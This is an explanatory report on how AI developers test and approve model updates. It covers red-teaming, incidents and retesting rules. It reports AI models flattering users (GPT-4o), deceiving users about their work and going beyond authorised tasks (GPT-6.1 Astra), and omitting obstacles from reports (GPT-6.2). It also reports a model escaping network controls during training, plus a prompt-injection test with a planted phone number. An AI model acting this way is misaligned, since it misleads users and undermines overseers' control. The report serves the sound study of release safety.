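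The red-team exercise takes 120 hours, down from the original 300. The code that limits the records tool has not changed, so threat A, a customer reaching another customer's records, gets only 10 hours, enough to repeat the original attack and its variants. Threat B, the thief with an unlocked phone, gets 30. Threat C gets 80 because resistance to text planted in a record depends mostly on the model. The testers plant a false telephone number in a payment reference, and the new model gives it to the customer as the bank's helpline in 3 of 40 attempts, compared with 1 of 40 for the old model.

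These samples are far too small to show that the new model is worse, but a reproduced failure that could send customers to a fraudster needs a repair in either model. The scoping sheet had no grade for it, so the bank adds one and marks the finding high. The engineers change the tool so that it replaces telephone numbers in payment references before the model reads them. This repair is in the bank's own code, so it will survive the next model change, whereas a new line in the prompt might not.

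The head of digital banking approves the release on 28 August. She writes in her summary that the tests could not have detected a rise in leaks from one conversation in 100,000 to two, so the argument against leaks depends on the tool's code. The bank applies the stop rule of 45 wrong figures in 10,000 conversations at the 5% stage, and counts 27 in the first week and 33 in the second.

By 1 October every customer has the new model, and the bank can return to the old one for two more months. Staff rehearse the switch back during the first week, when a fault is most likely to appear. After 1 December the old model is no longer available, so the bank can only roll back to the menu.

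The bank closes the change with a final record of the test results, what the tests could have missed, the approver's decision, the counts from each stage, and the new configuration, which becomes the baseline. It adds the joint-account questions and the false telephone number to the regression suite. It also budgets for repeating the process, because GPT-5 had only 16 months between the date on its pinned version and its shutdown.

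## Where have update gates failed, and where have they held?

The bank's smooth change of model was an invented example. Companies rarely publish what happens at their release gates, but six cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to compare. In three of them, a faulty change reached users before anyone stopped it. In the other three, the developer found a weakness before release and had to decide whether to go ahead.

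| Case | What changed | Who found the fault | How long users had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model's training | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | About five days |
| Grok, May 2025 | The system prompt | Users | Several hours |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | The serving software | Users, then Anthropic | Up to about a month |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A new model | OpenAI, before release | Never released |
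| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | An updated model | OpenAI, before release | OpenAI released it knowingly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Two new models | OpenAI, before release | OpenAI adjusted both models first |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The update of April 2025 made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. OpenAI says its replies flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites an unverified account from a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week,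 so even a rare reply of that kind could have reached many of them.

The cause was how OpenAI trains its updates. During reinforcement learning, *reward signals* score the model's replies to a prompt, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight OpenAI gives each one shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The main reward signal had been weakened, and OpenAI believes the ratings amplified the effect. It also found that stored memories made the problem worse in some cases, but it saw no evidence of a general effect.

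Neither of OpenAI's two accounts measures how much each change contributed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the ratings seemed to be a new influence on training, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI's first statement describes training on such ratings as normal practice. The April change may therefore have added a signal based on data that OpenAI was already using in training, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the two uses are related.

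Before launch, the update went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What OpenAI did | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ran fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Spot checks | Had experienced model designers talk to the model at length, which staff call "vibe checks" | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
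| Safety evaluations | Tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also for answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B test | Gave the model to a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI red-teams only frontier models and products that bring new risks, so a personality update could reach hundreds of millions of people without being red-teamed. Red-teaming might not have helped here anyway, unless its scope had included harm that involves no attacker.

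None of the four reviews measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a pre-launch test. The expert testers were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and the test. A model could do well on the test by learning to flatter users or by becoming more useful.

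OpenAI then weighed the good scores against the testers' unease. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was giving the automated evaluations and the A/B test more weight than the human testers' judgment.

His criticism is fair, though it is easier to make in hindsight. We don't know how often OpenAI's testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose they object to 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, and that one update in 20 is bad. Their objection raises the chance that an update is bad from 5% to about 12%. That wouldn't justify canceling the update, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what was bothering them. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' subjective impressions. It could also have asked the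 testers for the replies they disliked, written a test from them and run it on the old and new versions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They edited the system prompt that night and began the 24-hour rollback on Monday. OpenAI therefore saw the fault about three days after the release began and took roughly two more days to remove it.

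A slower rollout might not have made much difference. OpenAI had already A/B tested the model on a small group of users, and its measurements were favourable. Another week at 5% of users would have helped only if OpenAI had measured something else, such as how often the model endorsed a plainly bad plan.

OpenAI afterwards promised to let concerns about personality and reliability block a launch, add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give spot checks more weight in the final decision, and sometimes offer a new model first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. It promised to announce even subtle updates from then on and to explain their known limitations.

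The promised volunteer testing is of limited use because people who volunteer to try a new chatbot early are likely to be enthusiasts, and they may enjoy flattery as much as the people in the A/B test did. The sycophancy tests address the problem more directly, but they cover only the fault that OpenAI had just discovered.

### Grok's system prompt, May and July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the instructions Grok received before each reply. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that Grok then spread false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours, even in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed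 the fault.

BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reports that an employee changed Grok's live prompt and that xAI admitted the change had skipped its normal code review. xAI therefore had a review procedure, but at least one employee could edit the live prompt without going through it.

xAI explained the incident publicly on 16 May and announced three measures. It would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, monitor Grok around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and track code. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that xAI hopes publication will build public trust.

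Publishing Grok's prompt lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but usually after it has gone live. It also works only if the published file matches the prompt Grok receives. An employee who can edit the live prompt directly can leave the public file unchanged, and readers would be checking the wrong text, much as the Air Force's engineers had the wrong records for Atlas. xAI could prevent this by having its release software take the prompt from the published file and reject any version that a second person has not approved.

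That kind of technical lock matters more than another rule because the May incident was not the first. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an "unauthorized" prompt change for an incident in February. When Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll in May, xAI did not immediately say whether that month's prompt change was responsible. With a dated copy of every prompt, staff could have asked Grok the same question many times under the old and new prompts and compared the answers that day.

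In July 2025 xAI reversed further changes to Grok's prompts after the chatbot gave racist replies, The Decoder reports. Less is on record about how those changes went live. If they passed the review introduced in May, the case shows a limit of that remedy. A reviewer can confirm that an edit was authorized and read the new wording, but can't reliably predict how the model will respond to it. Testing the old and new prompts on a set of political questions would have been a better check in July, but it would have made no difference in May unless the release software had also required it.

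### Claude's serving faults, August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic changed only the software that ran its Claude models, and some users got worse replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why in unusual detail. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own adjustments, but Anthropic aims to give users the same quality on all of them.

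The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a much longer *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A routing error sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, and the replies were worse. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which misrouted many more of them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

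A fault in a small share of requests can still affect many people. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 45 of them has a 30% chance of at least one bad reply. Anthropic found that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some people were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go back to the same wrong server.

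The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's chips. Claude writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious errors.

The third fault came from a repair. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, discards the unlikely ones, and picks at random from the rest. When Claude runs on Google's chips, this calculation is spread across many of them, and they have to agree on the most likely token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others more precise 32-bit ones, so the chips sometimes disagreed and the most likely token was dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote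 the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. Without the workaround, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The argument for removing the workaround was wrong because nobody knew everything the old code was doing, though the argument would have seemed sensible to anyone reviewing the rewrite. The approximate method failed only with some models and batch sizes, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result.

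Anthropic's normal checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and a first release to small "canary" groups. The company says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The decline may also have been too small to detect when few requests went to the wrong servers. Suppose engineers ask 1,000 questions through the live service, and Claude answers 90% correctly on the right servers but only 60% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers, the expected score falls by about a quarter of a point, while chance alone typically moves it by about one point. At the peak of 16%, the score would fall by almost five points, which this test would probably detect. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that its regular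 evaluations had not covered them adequately.

Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also contributed to the delay by limiting when engineers can read conversations that users have not reported, though these rules protect people and are worth keeping.

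Reversing the faults took different amounts of time.

| Fault | Began | Anthropic's repair on its own service |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 16 September |
| Stray characters and broken code | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Likeliest token dropped | 25 or 26 August | Rollback for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September |

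The routing fix did not reach Amazon's cloud service until 18 September. Anthropic also closed part of the incident too early. On 9 September Willison quoted a status notice that listed two of the faults as resolved. Three days later, according to the log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), staff found that one of the two had also affected Claude Opus 3.

Anthropic afterwards added a test for unexpected characters, which software can run on every reply. It built evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the serving software, and began developing tools for tracing user complaints without reading more private conversations. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

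Some customers suspected that Anthropic was deliberately giving them a weaker model when demand was high. Anthropic denied this outright. Most customers could not have checked for themselves, because while the misrouting rate was 0.8%, a company that sent 100 fixed prompts a night would have had, on average, fewer than one misrouted.

### Separate safety reports for OpenAI's updates

OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to explain even subtle updates is easier to check than its promises about internal decisions, but the company was slow to keep it at first. On 3 October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental-health experts, it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which compared the update with the earlier version, came out on 27 October, more than three weeks later.

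OpenAI's table for the August 2026 ChatGPT update compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna with four earlier versions. On difficult prompts about violent crime, the safety score rose from 0.901 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.967 for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, then fell to 0.959 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for non-violent crime rose from 0.987 to 0.997 between the June and August versions. OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those in older system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets have changed since. Results for old and new versions tested by the same method are therefore much more useful than a new score on its own.

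The update of 7 October 2026 changed both the models and who used them. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September for work and programming, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) noted that they were not yet available in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. In October Luna became the chat model for people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published the same day, reports tests covering users under 18, mental health, jailbreaks spread over several turns, factual errors and deception of users. Several of these matter much more in private conversation than in office work, so a separate report was justified even where the models had changed little.

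OpenAI updated Luna again on 29 October, to make its replies shorter and less flattering, and published another addendum. The new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. Infobae reports these results from the addendum:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
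| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health questions, and MentalHealthBench covers mental-health situations. The drop of 0.8 on HealthBench's professional version could easily be noise. The drop on MentalHealthBench is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version had a similar error, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 30.

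OpenAI released the update anyway. Its tests had found the regression, so this gate did not fail the way the GPT-4o gate had. The approver accepted lower accuracy in exchange for a change in style. That may have been reasonable, because the new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, and flattery can do harm that a factual test doesn't measure. But in 2025 OpenAI had named hallucination and reliability as concerns that could block a launch, and that commitment was meant to cover results like a rise in errors on every measure.

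Outsiders can't judge the trade-off because OpenAI published more about the model's factual errors than about its reduced flattery. According to Infobae, the AI site Mixed observed that OpenAI's announcement contained no sample conversations or comparative results showing how much less the model flatters. The factual error rates appear only in a chart. The change also mostly didn't affect paying customers, since Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version only after they had used up their GPT-6 messages.

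### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due in October. It would have gone into ChatGPT and Codex to handle long tasks with little human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when this was unsafe.

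GPT-6.1 Astra suffered less than its predecessor from "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the gains in persistence did not outweigh those faults.

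The gain and the faults may have a common cause. An agent that gives up when it lacks permission to open a file is annoying but harmless. If training rewards it for finishing the task regardless, it may start looking for another way into the file. OpenAI had to balance persistence against unauthorised action, according to Mint. A model's task completion rate can therefore rise because the model is bypassing permissions. No release should be blocked or approved on that rate without a matching test of how the model completed its tasks.

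Here the gate held, and no public user was exposed to the fault. The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference, and held back a model it had expected to launch within weeks. This makes it better evidence of a working gate than a delay nobody would have noticed. None of the three press accounts includes a test score or the threshold the model missed, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed narrowly or badly.

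Circumstances may also have made the decision easier. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over experimental models that had entered outside systems, including an Australian health database, and Altman had just joined calls for slower development. On 20 September, a different model had used a weakness in OpenAI's network controls to reach a public chatbot during training, while it was supposed to be offline. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI would have found it hard to defend releasing a model that had exceeded its authority in tests, and might have decided differently in a quieter month.

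OpenAI continued with other models in the 6.1 series. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users, or takes a planted shortcut when a hacking exercise becomes difficult. These tests cover behavior close to the faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI had already run similar tests on earlier models.

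### Weaker jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to users on 17 November 2026 after finding that both resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests" in response, and comments that this partly solved the problem. OpenAI had already replayed jailbreaks from earlier periods against GPT-6 Astra, so it could measure such a decline by running the same attacks on the two new models.

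A model's *refusal boundary* separates the requests it will answer from those it will decline. Its jailbreak resistance is how well it keeps to that boundary when someone disguises a request. Making a model refuse earlier doesn't necessarily make it harder to fool, but it can still reduce harm by widening the margin between the answers it gives freely and the dangerous ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the new boundary may obtain only what the old version would have told anyone. A jailbreak that removes refusals altogether would be just as useful to an attacker as before.

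This control hurts legitimate users whose questions lie between the old and new boundaries. OpenAI had already built a narrower version of it into GPT-6 Astra, which can refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk. With GPT-6.2, it also restricted the versions with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of separately approved customers. Restricting access protects against misuse by unapproved users without making the model less useful to everyone else, but it depends on how well the company vets the customers it approves.

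It is unclear how OpenAI decided that the adjusted models were good enough. thezvi's "partly" suggests that some loss of resistance remained. If so, OpenAI approved a new version that was weaker than the old one in one respect because it was better in others, as it had done with Luna a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI also reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not accurately tell users what it had done. The fault in GPT-6.2 may have been much milder, and OpenAI reports that both GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But OpenAI has not published a threshold for honest reporting, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 passed the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or was held to a different one.

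### Which failures become public

These cases are a poor sample of what happens at release gates. Users could see the faults in GPT-4o and Grok and post screenshots. The serving faults in Claude were harder to see and lasted much longer. An update that gave slightly worse advice to people with a rare illness might go unnoticed, and the company might keep treating it as a success.

Outsiders can easily miss the faults that a gate catches early. Suppose a company produces 50 faulty updates in a year, its tests stop 45 of them, and users notice two of the five that get through. Another company's tests stop only five of 50, and users notice two of the 45 that get through. If neither company reports the updates it stopped, outsiders see two failures and no successes at each, although the first company's gate stopped 90% of its faulty updates and the second's stopped 10%.

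The known updates are too few to give a good estimate of how often updates fail. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and is known to have rolled back one. If each update had the same independent chance of needing a rollback, the 95% interval for that chance would run from about 0.5% to 72%. That range covers only faults bad enough for OpenAI to reverse the update.

The cases in which a gate held have another bias, because the developer chooses most of what the public learns about them. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, since a newspaper reported the decision. All three cases come from OpenAI, which now lists separate reports for many of its updates on a page called *Deployment safety*. They are better evidence of what OpenAI discloses than of how its gate compares with other developers' gates.

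Companies could make their records more informative by publishing how many candidate updates reached the gate each year, how many they stopped, how many they released with a known regression, and how many they rolled back. These counts would omit faults that nobody noticed. To estimate those, a company could build a deliberately flawed update, such as a model trained to flatter, and send it through the normal review without telling the reviewers. If they approve it, the company learns of the weakness in its review before users do, as long as a second check keeps the flawed update from going live.

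## When must a changed model be tested again?

In all six cases, the developer decided how much testing the change needed. Companies have written rules about when a change requires a new safety assessment, and legislators have begun to add their own. Each rule has a *trigger*, the event that obliges a developer to assess a model again. A trigger can be a date, an amount of extra training, a gain in capability, a new purpose, or the failure of an argument the developer was relying on.

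### Company policies respond mainly to new capability

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them and finds that all except Cohere's, xAI's and Nvidia's specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attack, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a level whose risks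 OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. That can include an incremental update whose capability rises unexpectedly, or a new way of offering an old model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using the existing levels on 1 September, when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber-attack. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the text doesn't define that standard. OpenAI therefore had to write the standard and judge whether it had met it, and it released the model two days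 after the rating.

Anthropic used to have numerical triggers. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new assessment if a model's *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval from three months to six, because it thought a rushed evaluation would probably underestimate the model (Anthropic, 2026). That is a reasonable concern, but a longer interval also lets more untested changes accumulate.

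Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has replaced those numbers. Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report*, which assesses the dangers of its models together, every three to six months. Between reports, it must provide a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of judging that the risk of sabotage or automated research has significantly increased.

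The policy doesn't define "significantly". A system card that covers these risks also counts as a public analysis, so it moves the point of comparison forward. Ten successive small gains might never trigger a separate analysis, even if the tenth model is far more capable than the first. The regular Risk Report should catch this, but perhaps months after the tenth model went live.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

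Anthropic also changes the policy itself often, and issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the changes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Even when a revision improves a threshold, assessments made under different versions may not be comparable, for the same reason that a new test score is hard to compare with an old one. Anthropic reduces the problem by publishing a marked-up copy of most revisions.

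Google DeepMind's rule also depends on capability. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a secondhand summary, quotes the September 2025 version as requiring a risk assessment when a new model is first deployed externally, and another for later versions of the model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added Tracked Capability Levels to the existing Critical Capability Levels in some areas. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement but says the new governance section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement.

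Companies can also restrict releases when their written triggers don't require it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A company that does this needs to define "new model" for the pause, since an update under an old name can change behaviour as much as a release under a new one.

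### State laws leave the definition to the developer

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

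The statute requires each large developer to explain, in a published framework, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The statute sets no threshold of its own. Developers know their own training processes, and any number written into the law would soon be out of date. But this approach also lets a developer choose a definition that few of its updates will meet.

The passage that METR reproduces requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A company that sets a trigger for retesting and then ignores it may therefore break the law, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Such commitments used to be voluntary, and they are now legally binding only if they are in the document that the company designates as its framework.

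OpenAI has designated a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework for California and its public summary for the EU. The Preparedness Framework covers cases where OpenAI's practices go beyond the law. So if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the duty to comply under California's SB 53 would not obviously apply. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, which might cover some such cases. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

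New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union has three separate rules

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that decides whether a person gets a loan, to repeat the system's *conformity assessment* after a *substantial modification*. A substantial modification is a change made after release that the original assessment did not foresee, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The conformity assessment checks that the system meets those requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out this check itself.

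This rule probably wouldn't apply to the bank's customer-service assistant. But if the bank began using it to score loan applications, the new purpose would make the system high-risk, and the bank would take on a provider's duties even though another company had trained the model. These duties aren't yet in force, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

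The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address the separate question of whether a company that modifies someone else's *general-purpose model*, one that can do many kinds of task, has become the provider of a new model. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original developer makes the change, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model.

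The most demanding rule for updates is in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of the most capable models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a *model report* explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that the explanation has been seriously weakened. Examples include material changes in the model's capabilities or tendencies, whether from further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the full risk assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

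OpenAI's governance framework adopts the same idea and commits the company to documenting the conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". A developer that does this well will have a list of retesting triggers, written when it understood the argument best.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump has called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

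An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a retest its own policy required. However, the auditor needs a rule to audit against, and the accord's reported measures cover supervision, not which updates need testing. The accord's value for change control therefore depends on the company policies and state laws above.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do | Who checks | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
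|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Plausible chance of reaching a risk level that existing safeguards don't cover | Capability tests, and safeguards if the model reaches the level | Internal panel, leadership, board committee | None | In use, but OpenAI is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Every 3 to 6 months, or a significantly more capable model | Risk Report or separate analysis | Chief executive and a designated officer, sometimes outsiders | None | In use |
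| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | First deployment, or a material gain in capability (September 2025 version) | Risk assessment | Internal governance | None | In use, as version 3.1 |
| California's SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" model | Transparency report | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Close to California's | State authorities | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
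| EU rule on high-risk systems | Unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose | New conformity assessment | Usually the provider, under national supervision | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious weakening of the safety argument | Updated model report, with a full risk assessment before a deliberate change | AI Office | Fines of the same size for breaching the Act itself | Voluntary to sign, and the Commission can enforce the Act |
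| White House Accord | None reported | Internal controls, auditor, board committee | External auditor | None | Signed, voluntary |

### How small changes get past the triggers

Kaplan's experiment, in which fine-tuning on harmful medical answers made a small model behave much worse when it did not reason first, shows how little training it can take to change behaviour. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The model has nine billion weights. If each of the 6,000 answers contained 500 tokens, one pass through them would take

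6 × 9 billion × 3 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

If the model's original training used ten trillion tokens, the same formula gives 5.4 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 1.8 × 10²³. Under the Commission's test, the company that fine-tuned the model would count as a new provider only if its fine-tuning had passed that threshold, which is about a million times the computation it used. The token counts are assumptions, but no realistic values would close a gap that large.

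The Commission set the threshold high to avoid treating every small firm that adapts a model as if it had built one. The threshold makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't measure whether a modified model is still safe. Anthropic's old fourfold rule had the same weakness, although its six-month limit on accumulated fine-tuning partly made up for it.

Capability triggers miss a different set of changes. A model can become more willing to help with something dangerous without becoming any better at it. It can also begin to flatter people, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update, a harm far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The table below applies four rules to three invented updates, none of which uses much computation.

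| Update | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new reward signal makes the model flatter users | Probably no new assessment | No separate analysis | Depends on the developer's definition | Only if it weakens the argument about severe risks |
| Extra training on ordinary office work weakens refusals of weapons questions | Perhaps, if the safeguards report no longer fits | No separate analysis, but the next Risk Report should cover it | Depends on the developer's definition | Yes, if the change is material |
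| A longer reasoning time makes the model much better at biology | Yes, if it might reach a new level | Yes, if "significantly" more capable | Depends on the developer's definition | Yes |

The second update is the most worrying because the danger comes from skills the model already had. SecureBio found this kind of problem before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, when the model's refusals proved weak. A capability trigger would not have required SecureBio's test, because the model's biological ability had not clearly jumped. OpenAI ordered the test anyway because it was launching a new model, but an update to an old model might not have been tested.

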